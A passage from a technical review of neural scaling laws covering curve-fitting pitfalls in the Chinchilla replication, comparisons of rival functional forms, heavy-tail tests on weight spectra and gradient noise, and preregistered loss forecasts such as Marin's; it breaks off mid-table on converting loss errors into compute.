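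The curves diverge outside the range of the data. The true law reaches a loss of 2.01 at x = 4.6 million, but the curve with a floor of 1.9 predicts that loss at x = 19,000, which is about 240 times too small. That curve also predicts a loss of 1.95, below the true floor, at x = 590,000.

An uncertain exponent would make forecasts less precise even if the floor were known, and an uncertain floor adds to the error. Zhao and Ren point out that the error from the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the forecast's distance. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted excess over the floor changes by about 15% at a thousand times the scale of the largest run.

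### The Chinchilla fit, repeated

Hoffmann and colleagues published their runs only as figures. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from the drawing instructions in one figure's file. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had very little data for their model size and fitted the equation to the other 240, using the penalty and grid of starting values that Hoffmann and colleagues had published.

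| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | New fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The floor and the data exponent rose together, as they do in the worked example. The loss attributed to limited data for Chinchilla fell from 0.142 in the original fit to 0.075 in the new one, which roughly halves the estimated gain from more text. The new fit also changes the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 40 billion parameters from their direct fit, while the new fit gives about 72 billion, with 18 tokens per parameter. This is very close to the model they built based on their other two methods.

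Two mistakes explain the discrepancy. One was rounding, which accounts for most of the gap between the published equation and the data. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file have 0.2849. Because D is on the order of 100 billion, the difference changes the data term by 13%. Gopher's data term is 0.251 with an exponent of 0.28 and 0.221 with 0.2849.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in the optimization by averaging the Huber penalties over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the value being minimized hundreds of times smaller. The improvement from each step shrank by the same factor, so the optimizer stopped before reaching the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

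Stopping the optimizer too early also made the margin of error far too narrow. In each of the original paper's bootstrap fits, the optimizer stopped close to where it started, so the fits agreed regardless of which runs were sampled. The paper gave an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, while Besiroglu and colleagues found one about 0.05 wide, or about fifty times as wide. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would require about 50² times their 240 runs, or 600,000, but the original study had between 400 and 500.

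Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from a colour scale, which limited their precision, so their reading errors might have widened the interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this by decoding 115 runs from another figure in the paper, which shows the losses on an axis. Their interval for a was still 0.045 wide, so imprecise reading is not the cause. They offered a second explanation for the narrow interval, which reappears if each bootstrap fit starts from the final parameters of the original fit, a common shortcut, instead of starting a new search.

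The two explanations are compatible. Starting from the old answer would do little harm if the optimizer always reached the best fit for the new sample, so the shortcut probably does harm because of the same failure to move away from the starting point. Li and colleagues found support for this when they started the optimizer from the published Chinchilla parameters. It returned almost the same parameters, although a search over the full grid found a better fit to the same data.

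The main practical conclusion, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, still holds because a is near 0.5, and all three methods now agree on it. The individual constants are much less certain. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, a stayed at 0.51, but β rose to 0.45 and B went from 2,085 to 12,530. The standard error on B was 61,650, so there would be no point in looking for a formula that explains its value. Even the ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain for budgets of 10^26 operations or more, where it could be anywhere from 4 to 40.

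### Bias from the parabola

Fitting parabolas avoids the difficult search but introduces an error that would occur even without noise. At a fixed budget, the loss is the sum of a term that falls with model size at a rate set by α and a term that rises at a rate set by β. Unless α and β are equal, one side of the loss curve is steeper than the other, and a parabola, which is always symmetric, has its lowest point in the wrong place.

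Czech and colleagues showed this with noise-free losses calculated from the published Chinchilla equation, centring each set of model sizes on the true optimum. When the sizes ran from half to twice the best one, the parabolas underestimated the best number of tokens for a budget of 10^24 operations by 0.3%. When they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the error was 5.1%. On a surface where α was three times β, it reached 23%. More runs over the same range would not remove this error, because there is no noise to average out.

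In these tests the exponent a was still exactly right, because the parabola misses the best size by the same factor at every budget, which moves the fitted line up or down without tilting it. But experimenters have to guess where the optimum is, and their guesses may get worse as budgets grow. When Czech and colleagues let the centre of the range drift from the optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimal number of tokens at the largest, the exponent was wrong as well. On the surface with very unequal exponents, the combined error in the number of tokens reached 35%.

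They then estimated the cost for Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta whose largest member took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Parabolas fitted to Meta's published small runs gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit to the same points. If the direct fit is right, a budget 6.5% smaller, split correctly, would reach the same loss as training with the parabolas' token count. At $2 per processor-hour, that saves $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

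This estimate assumes that another fitted curve is correct, even at a scale thousands of times larger than that of the runs. The asymmetry of the valley cannot be the main cause of the estimated waste, because the two exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal. In a simulation with those exponents and badly centred samples, the waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000. The larger figure seems to come from weaknesses in the published runs. After Czech and colleagues removed points far from the centre and budgets without a clear valley, the two methods gave nearly the same answer.

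A direct fit also makes better use of the data. In simulations where neither method was biased, estimating the exponent from parabolas gave about eight times the variance of a direct fit.

### Different curves that fit equally well

The valley may be so long and flat that widely separated points in it are almost equally low, even if a perfect optimizer could find the lowest one. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for different models that explain the same data about equally well. Their first example has ten artificial runs with 2% noise. Two curves fitted these runs with total penalties within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

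Mlodozeniec and Frei then examined four real collections of 81 to 149 runs, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3. For each, they ran the standard direct fit from 3,125 starting points and searched for other parameters that fitted the runs at least as well. From these they took the two curves with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute used. The predicted compute needed to reach a chosen loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection.

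Some of this range reflects poor optimization. The standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and fewer other curves would do as well as a fit closer to the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei could not calculate how wide the range would remain at the minimum, because the computation for five parameters was too demanding. But their search for extreme curves was not exhaustive, so the range for the standard fits may be wider than they reported.

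The disagreement also looks larger when expressed as a factor of compute than as a difference in loss. In the refitted Chinchilla equation, the excess of the loss over its floor falls as compute to the power −0.18, so at Chinchilla's scale, 14 times as much compute would lower the loss by about 0.06, or 3%. That difference is acceptable to a developer who wants to know roughly what loss to expect, but not to one who wants to know how much compute is needed to reach a given loss.

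One of the four collections comes from Marin, whose forecast over the same distance proved accurate. Equally good alternatives are therefore no evidence that a published curve is wrong, but the small runs alone gave little reason to prefer it to them.

### What papers leave out

Readers can check for these problems only if a paper explains how it fitted the curve. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a fitted scaling law, but only 28 described the curve fitting. Forty described how they trained the models and 29 how they evaluated them. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 released the measured scores or the saved models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or operations. Most reported no meaningful check of the law, such as a test on runs left out of the fit.

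Li and colleagues tested how much the missing details matter by varying the choices one at a time on three collections of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Changing the learning rates, the range of model sizes or the optimizer's starting points could shift the recommended model size substantially. Changing the penalty had a smaller but still noticeable effect. The shifts often differed in direction between collections, so a reader can't correct for a choice that a paper doesn't mention. The survey ends with a checklist that would help authors disclose these choices, but it doesn't establish which ones are right.

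### Which remedies help

Failures of optimization are the easiest to fix. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B exactly, so Czech and colleagues search over only two parameters instead of five. This removes the nearly flat directions, which belong mostly to A and B, from the search. In simulations with noise and badly centred samples, the largest error in a was 34% with this method, 44% with the standard grid of starts, 296% with a single random start and 716% with parabolas. The method requires squared errors, so it does not work with the usual Huber penalty on logarithms.

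Mlodozeniec and Frei keep the usual penalty and search the whole space of parameters. Their program divides the space into boxes and calculates, for each box, a lower bound on the penalty of every curve inside it. If the best curve found so far has a penalty below that bound, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation. When it finishes, the user knows how far the result can be from the true minimum. A variant of the program gives the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. Researchers could publish this range with their best curve to show how ambiguous the data are, but they would need better data to narrow it.

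More informative runs can supply such data. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), a study of models that link images to text, reports that its forecasts became less uncertain as more points were added to the fit. The study's largest runs were kept out of the fit and used to choose between candidate curves. Zhao also recommends testing a fit on runs left out of it. For parabolas, it helps to use a narrow range of model sizes, centred as closely as possible on the valley. Poor tuning has to be corrected before fitting, because no penalty function can recover the loss a well-tuned model would have had.

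Each point in the collections that Mlodozeniec and Frei used comes from a single run with one random starting state, so even a perfect fit to error-free records would not show how much the loss would change if someone trained the same model again. A bootstrap cannot completely fill that gap, because it only resamples existing runs. If every model in the set shares a badly chosen learning rate schedule, so will every resample, and the interval can be narrow around an estimate that results from the schedule.

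All the margins and ranges above also depend on the equation being correct. Czech and colleagues state this as a limitation, and the search by Mlodozeniec and Frei covers only curves of the form they chose. An equation with an extra term or a bend might fit the same runs just as well and give a forecast outside the range.

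## Comparisons between rival functional forms

Over the range of most experiments, several curves other than a power law are almost straight when both axes are logarithmic. Yet the usual argument for a power law is that the points lie on a straight line on such a plot.

### Four curves over a short range

The table compares four such curves. The power law uses the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size. The logarithm falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in x. The stretched exponential is an exponential decay in a small power of x, so it falls much more slowly than an ordinary exponential. The last curve has the shape of the upper tail of a lognormal distribution, which describes quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, it is a parabola that bends down very slowly.

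| Curve (u is log₁₀ x) | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: 4x^(−0.076) | 4.00 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 1.99 | 1.40 |
| Logarithm: 3.97 − 0.59u | 3.97 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| Stretched exponential: 7.22 exp(−0.6x^0.1) | 3.96 | 3.39 | 2.79 | 1.60 | 0.66 |
| Lognormal tail: 3.96 × 10^(−0.06u − 0.008u²) | 3.96 | 3.39 | 2.79 | 1.70 | 0.89 |

From x = 1 to x = 100, the other three curves stay within about 1% of the power law, so ordinary scatter between training runs could hide the difference. At 10,000 they are 15% to 20% below it, and at a million the four values range from 0.43 to 1.40. The logarithm reaches zero just past x = 5 million, so it can't be an exact law for a loss, but it could still be the best description of data that stop at 100.

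Widening the range of the data helps distinguish rival functional forms much more than adding points does. In *Dynamic Spatial Treatment Effects as Continuous Functionals* (2025), a study of access to healthcare, a power law and a logarithm fitted 32,520 points almost equally well. The fitted exponent was only 0.045, and x^(−k) is approximately 1 − k ln x when k is small. *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention* (2026) found that a logarithm fitted better than a power law in every yearly group of its data, but cautions that a power law with a small enough exponent could still resemble a logarithm over a narrow interval.

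A straight-line fit also omits the floor under the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fits a power law to six Pythia language models. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and increased the mean squared error almost tenfold.

### How to score rival forms

The most direct comparison is to fit each form to some of the runs and measure its error on the rest. If the held-out runs are chosen at random, most of them lie between runs used in the fit, so the test measures interpolation. Holding out the largest runs instead tests extrapolation, which is the main purpose of a scaling law. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page of fits to language models' loss on mathematics, leaves the two largest compute budgets out of its scaling fits so that readers can check the extrapolation.

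Researchers with too few runs to hold any out often use a score that penalises parameters. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood)

where k is the number of fitted parameters and the likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted form. Lower is better. For a least-squares fit to n points, the second term equals n times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant that is the same for every form. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has k ln(n) in place of 2k, which makes it stricter than AIC once there are eight points or more. An AIC difference of 2 is slight, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 after the penalty. A difference of 10 corresponds to about 150.

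AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when data are scarce. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the penalty, and *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) uses it to choose between a straight line with two parameters and a power law with four. With seven points, the total penalty is 7 for two parameters, 14 for three and 28 for four. Adding a fourth parameter therefore lowers AICc only if it cuts the mean squared error by a factor of more than about 7.4.

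A likelihood-ratio test is another option when one form is a special case of the other. If the extra parameter is useless, twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

The penalties in AIC and BIC correct for the tendency of flexible forms to fit noise, but they don't measure how well a form extrapolates. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) fitted 213 short growth curves from toy systems that discover equations. A stretched exponential had the best AIC for 49% of the curves and a plain power law for only 16% (41% and 22% by BIC), yet the plain power law gave the best forecasts beyond the fitted data. In five much longer runs, a power law that levels off did best in all five.

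The choice of rivals matters as much as the choice of score. An ordinary exponential flattens so quickly that almost any curve that flattens more slowly would beat it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that a power law beat an exponential by at least 13.9 AIC points in all five of its settings. Barkeshli and colleagues also used an exponential as the rival, and in most cases its squared error was 5 to 100 times larger. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) set a harder test by comparing five forms on ten collections of language. The power law came first in eight collections and was within 2 AICc points of the winner in the other two. In one collection, it led the exponential by only 0.3 points, which is too little to favor either form.

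### Breaks in the line

In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws as a replacement for the single power law. A broken power law has one exponent up to a certain scale and another beyond it, with a smooth bend in between. A simple version is

L = (X_c/X)^α₂ × (1 + X_c/X)^(α₁ − α₂)

where X is the amount of data or the model size. Far below the crossover X_c, the loss falls with exponent α₁, and far above it with exponent α₂. In the full version, every extra break adds three parameters. With enough breaks, the form can approximate any continuous positive curve over a limited range, as Caballero, Jaini and colleagues showed in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). A close fit is therefore no evidence for it by itself.

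In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light. They used seven dataset sizes, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and compared four functional forms by AICc. For model size, a power law with a floor had the best AICc. For dataset size, the best was a broken power law whose exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42. The break occurred at 27,000 to 52,000 materials, depending on the network.

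Three network designs gave similar results, so the steepening is probably real. The details are less certain, because only two or three of the seven dataset sizes lie above the bend and determine the second exponent. The selected form also has no free amplitude, so the loss at the bend, X_c, must equal 2^(α₁ − α₂), or about 0.83 to 0.86, regardless of the data. If Großmann and colleagues had measured the loss in other units, the same form could have put the bend somewhere else. They tried a version with an amplitude, but with only seven data points, the fourth parameter raises the AICc penalty by 14. The bend also depends on model size. It disappeared in networks with about a million parameters, which followed a single power law, and returned in larger ones.

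### Ceilings and repeated data

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list three structural failures of the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. First, it puts no upper limit on the loss. For 1,000 training tokens, the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues give a loss above 59 nats from the data term alone, although a model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4. Second, the formula can't represent overfitting, because its predicted loss always falls as the model gets larger. Third, it doesn't distinguish the number of different training examples from the total number seen, so it doesn't apply to training that repeats data.

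Their replacement has eight free parameters:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

T is the number of examples seen, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which follows from the type of loss and so needs no fitting. The last term in h grows with model size and represents overfitting. When h is small and no data repeat, the formula reduces approximately to the usual one.

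Bryant and Liu refitted several forms to nine collections of runs, holding out either the runs that used the most compute or those with the most data. Their own form had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. The table gives typical errors in the logarithm of the loss for the Chinchilla runs, where 0.01 is an error of about 1% in the loss.

| Form | Parameters | Runs used in the fit | Random fifth held out | Most expensive tenth held out |
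|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 5 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Farseer (a formula from 2025) | 9 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 9 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

The new form barely improves the fit. It predicts randomly chosen runs less accurately but high-compute runs much more accurately. Its error on the random fifths of the runs ranged from 0.005 to 0.090, so at least one fit went badly wrong, which the average doesn't show. The number of parameters alone can't explain its better extrapolation, because Farseer has more parameters and improves extrapolation less. A version of the new form with one fewer parameter extrapolated even better on the language-model collections, but did worse where data were scarce.

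The broken power law did poorly here for a different reason. Bryant and Liu followed the standard practice of combining model size and data into one variable before fitting the law, so it could not match even the runs it was fitted to. Its poor fit is therefore weak evidence about whether scaling curves have breaks.

### Interactions between size and data

In the usual formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on the 404 runs that the developers of Farseer had released. They estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly and found that larger models gain more from extra data. Their own formula adds a single exponent k:

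L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting the extra exponent k to 1 gives the usual formula. Adding the exponent reduced the average error on larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%, and on longer training from 1.98% to 0.88%. For the seven runs that had both larger models and longer training than the others, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. In a second collection, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the error on such runs fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, but there were only three of them.

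Barkeshli and colleagues found a sign of the same interaction in the Chinchilla runs. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. The interaction matters in practice because the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100 at the compute budgets of the largest models. Videau and colleagues report that the ratio from their formula follows the measured trend more closely.

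The unified form of Caballero and colleagues combines broken power laws in several variables, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate, and accounts for ceilings and overfitting. When fitted to smaller runs and tested on held-out ones, it extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Its error on the loss in the Chinchilla runs was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the usual formula and 1.0% for a plain broken power law in several variables.

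Caballero and colleagues attribute their formula's success at extrapolation to the way it combines its parts. They tested three simpler versions that can approximate the same curves if allowed enough breaks, and these extrapolated worse on most tasks. The comparison is a useful control, but the versions may not be equally flexible when limited to one or two breaks. They also report a limit on any such forecast. In a simulation without noise, the fit could predict the curve beyond a bend only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

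### Regression without a formula

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest giving up the two-variable formula. They fitted the Chinchilla runs with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from the losses of nearby runs. On held-out runs, both methods had little more than half the mean squared error of the usual formula. The neural network has more than 260,000 parameters and was trained on 192 runs, so counting its parameters, as AIC does, would be meaningless.

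The comparison held out a random fifth of the runs in each of 20 splits and averaged the results, so it tests interpolation. Barkeshli and colleagues write that their fits become less accurate near the edges of the data, and they trimmed the range of compute by hand before reading off the best model sizes. The result is good evidence that, within the range of the data, the usual formula misses some of the surface's shape. But a regression of this kind has no floor or exponent to use in extrapolating to a run a hundred times larger.

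The practical conclusion hardly differed between the network and the formula fitted to the same runs. The network's fit implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the formula gives a power of 0.51.

### Formulas found by automated search

The Farseer formula came from a partly automated search. *Predictable Scale* (2025) describes how its developers tried three transformations (none, a logarithm and a power) in each of four places, which allows 81 combinations, and kept the one with the lowest fitting error. Searching more forms increases the trials factor, so the chosen form's fit to the runs used in the search overstates how good the form is.

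Later tests of Farseer gave conflicting results. In the refits by Bryant and Liu, it extrapolated well on the runs its developers had used, with an error of 0.007 on those that took the most compute, against 0.022 for the usual formula. On small image-recognition tasks with repeated data, its errors were about four times those of the usual formula. Videau and colleagues got mixed results on data from Farseer's developers. With about 300 runs available for the fit, Farseer was worse than the usual formula in three of four tests, including the one inside the fitted range. When they fitted both formulas only to small models and short training runs, Farseer was better in all four. Bryant and Liu got a close fit to nearly the same runs, so the optimizer used by Videau and colleagues probably failed to find Farseer's best parameters in the larger fit, and a formula can do worse in a comparison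 just because it is hard to fit.

Language models can now run the whole search for a formula. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems up to an hour per task to write a scaling formula from published training records. They scored each formula on hidden, larger experiments by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the hidden results, and negative for worse ones. When the systems could use all the smaller experiments, their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law.

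The systems found forms that extrapolate, but the comparison favors them because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which the standard power law did poorly. In a second version, the systems had to buy each experiment at its recorded cost, and the median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. They tended to buy cheap experiments, which often covered too little of the range. One system bought eight points in each of four groups of models and two points in each of 14 others, then assumed that all the groups shared an exponent of 0.05. It scored −10.8, and the 14 groups with two points each accounted for 96% of the squared error.

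Tests with simple selection rules also favoured range over coverage. With 2% of the full budget, selecting experiments across each group's range of resource use gave the standard power law a median score of about zero, while selecting only the experiments that used the fewest resources in every group gave −1.46.

Hidden runs protect against a large trials factor only if nobody uses them to choose the winning formula. In this benchmark, eight systems with three attempts each produce up to 24 formulas per task. Anyone who picked the formula with the best hidden score would need new runs to measure how good it is. Luck could easily affect that choice, because the score changed sign between attempts on 20% to 47% of the tasks, depending on the system.

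### Power laws in the tails of distributions

Some claims about neural networks concern how often large values occur, as opposed to how loss changes with size. The standard test for a power-law tail comes from Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, who published it in 2009. It assumes that the number of values near x falls as x^(−α) above some threshold, and it has four steps:

1. For each possible threshold, estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood. With n values above the threshold x_min, the estimate is α = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min), and its standard error is about (α − 1)/√n.
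2. Keep the threshold at which the fitted curve and the data differ least, measured by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted model, repeat the whole fit on each, and count how often the gap is larger than in the real data. If this happens in 10% of them or fewer, reject the power law.
4. Compare the power law with other distributions by a likelihood ratio, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

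Passing the third step means only that the data do not contradict a power law. The fourth step is often inconclusive. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) repeats the warning of Clauset and colleagues that no test can reliably separate a power law from a lognormal unless the dataset is exceptionally large.

### The exponents of weight matrices

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney look for such tails in weight matrices, the tables of parameters that make up a network's layers. For a matrix W, they calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions, and fit a power law to the largest ones. They claim that well-trained layers have heavy tails, with exponents near 2 in the best cases. If this is right, an engineer could judge a network without test data. *SETOL* (2025), a later statement of the theory, treats 2 as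 a critical value and claims that smaller exponents between 2 and 6 tend to go with better models.

*SETOL* supports the critical value of 2 by noting that the variance of the distribution is infinite when the exponent is below 2, but the variance is infinite for any exponent up to 3. At 2, the mean becomes infinite as well. Neither can be infinite in a real matrix, which has a finite number of eigenvalues.

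Interpretations of other values differ between papers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats layers with exponents from 2 to 4 as well regularised, those with lower exponents as over-fitted and those with higher ones as under-trained. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) treats exponents below 2 as a sign that parts of the network have specialised. A layer with an exponent of 5 is under-trained by the first paper's criteria but within the normal range in *SETOL*. The estimates are also imprecise. With 50 eigenvalues in the tail, an exponent of 3 has a standard error of about 0.28, and this figure assumes that the eigenvalues are independent, which they are not.

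Tests partly support a power law for the spectra of weight matrices. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* found that a power law fitted some matrices significantly better than an exponential did, and that this held for one matrix in the encoder's first layer regardless of dataset or architecture. But the exponential is again a weak alternative. According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), a power law with an exponential cut-off can describe these spectra more informatively, in which case a single exponent does not fully summarize them.

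*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) raises a stronger objection. It compared ordinary transformers with versions that replace the normalisation layers with a function that limits large values. The altered networks had lower exponents at every size tested. In the smallest, trained on a million tokens, the average fell from 5.37 to 3.14. In the largest, trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the altered network's layers had exponents below 6, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary one. Lower exponents are supposed to indicate a better network, but the altered network's loss was 27.9% higher. The exponents come from one random starting state, while the loss comparison used three. Exponents are therefore unreliable for ranking networks of different designs, because a change in architecture can lower them while making the network worse. They may still work for similar networks, since Martin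 and Mahoney reported that exponents follow quality among those.

### The dispute over gradient noise

The second claim about tails concerns the randomness of training. At each step, the learning algorithm estimates the gradient (the slope of the loss) from a small random batch of examples. The gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient over all the data. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Umut Şimşekli and colleagues argued that this noise is too heavy-tailed to be Gaussian (bell-shaped). They modelled it with stable distributions, whose tail index is at most 2. An index of 2 gives the Gaussian, and any lower value gives infinite variance. Their estimates of the index were well below 2.

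The estimator assumes that the noise follows a stable distribution, so a low index does not show that this family fits better than other non-Gaussian ones. In 2021, Zeke Xie and colleagues also objected that Şimşekli and colleagues had pooled the noise of all the parameters in a network and treated the values as draws from one distribution. Some parameters are noisier than others, and a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has heavy tails. For example, suppose 99% of parameters have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. About one pooled value in 200 is then more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 1.7 million for a single Gaussian. When Xie and colleagues measured the noise across batches instead of across parameters, it looked approximately Gaussian.

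Other tests found that whether gradient noise has heavy tails depends on the conditions. Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that with batches of 256 examples or more, the noise was close to Gaussian at least early in training. One would expect this from the central limit theorem, since a batch gradient is an average over examples. In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues found heavy tails in the size of the noise for BERT, a language model, but not for an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

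## Predictions made before the large run

Outsiders usually can't check whether a team chose its formula before or after seeing the runs it held out. If the team publishes its forecast before the large run starts, the result can't have influenced the forecast. After publishing, the team can no longer switch to another equation, drop a small run that fits poorly or measure the loss on different text.

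These choices matter even when researchers make them for good reasons. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula with four free constants to five small runs and used it to predict runs that took about 300 times as much compute. To find suitable small models, they trained 435 candidates, kept those with the lowest loss for their compute, removed a group that had done better than the trend, and picked four that followed it. By then they had also trained models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and they found that a curve through the four small models came close to these too. They disclose all of this and have a plausible explanation for the group they removed. But they could reasonably have made several of these choices differently, and they already knew some of the larger models' results when they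 made them.

Trying only ten formulas can be enough to produce an impressive match. If their forecasts are spread evenly over a range of 10%, one of them will be within 0.5% of the result, wherever in that range it falls. Curves that fit the same small runs almost equally well can easily differ by 10% at 300 times the compute.

### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast should be specific enough for someone outside the team to judge it wrong. It might read: "A 25-billion-parameter model, trained on 628 billion tokens by the attached recipe, will have a loss of 2.03 on the attached texts at its last step. The forecast fails if the loss differs from 2.03 by more than 0.01." The team should also attach the formula, its fitted constants and the list of runs used to fit them. It has to decide beforehand whether a run that crashes, stops early or changes its data halfway counts as a failure,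 because afterwards it could easily find a reason to excuse the result.

The recipe must include rules for everything that changes with scale. In Delphi, a set of language models from Marin, a written rule turns each compute budget into a model design. Another rule scales the learning rate with the number of training tokens to the power −0.3, so longer runs use a lower rate. Between the reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and the largest run of 628 billion, this rule alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its original value. If the team had chosen the rate by watching the large run, the small runs would not have followed the same recipe as the large one.

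The width of the error band should reflect both the uncertainty of the fit and the variation between repeated runs. Marin trained the Delphi models at its three largest budgets from several random starting states, which allows a direct estimate of that variation.

### The forecasts and their results

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast, for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reported that it was very accurate. But it published the forecast and the result together, in a graph. The report didn't disclose the model's size or compute, so nobody outside OpenAI could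 repeat the fit or convert the error in loss into an equivalent amount of compute.

Marin's forecast for Delphi is much easier to check, because Marin has released the checkpoints, the recipe code and the data behind its graphs. The team fitted its law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 operations and registered a prediction for a run of 10^23, about 300 times the largest of those. The prediction came within 0.2% of the final loss.

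The team then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The first large one had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, and also took about 10^23 operations. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported a registered loss of 2.252 and a lower final loss. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, put the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252. A second model, Snowball, had only 2 billion active parameters but trained on ten times as many tokens. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reported that it also came within 1% of its target.

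The project's largest forecast so far was for a model with 535 billion parameters, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. The model has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, 25 times as many as Delphi's largest run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources.

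### Converting loss into compute

An error of 1% sounds small, but loss changes so slowly that 1% can represent a lot of compute. If the excess of the loss over its floor E falls as compute to the power −γ, a run that ends below its forecast has done as well as the formula expected from a run with more compute, by a factor of

((forecast loss − E) / (actual loss − E))^(1/γ)

The Chinchilla equation, as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, has a loss floor of 1.817 and an exponent γ of 0.178. At 10^23 operations, it predicts a loss of 2.032 for a model of the best size, which is 0.215 above the floor. If the actual loss is 1% lower, at 2.012, the excess is only 0.195. The ratio of the two excesses is 1.10, and raising it to the power 1/0.178 gives 1.7, so the equation overestimates the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.012 by about 70%.

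| Compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Compute factor for a 0.2% error | For a 1% error | For a 3% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
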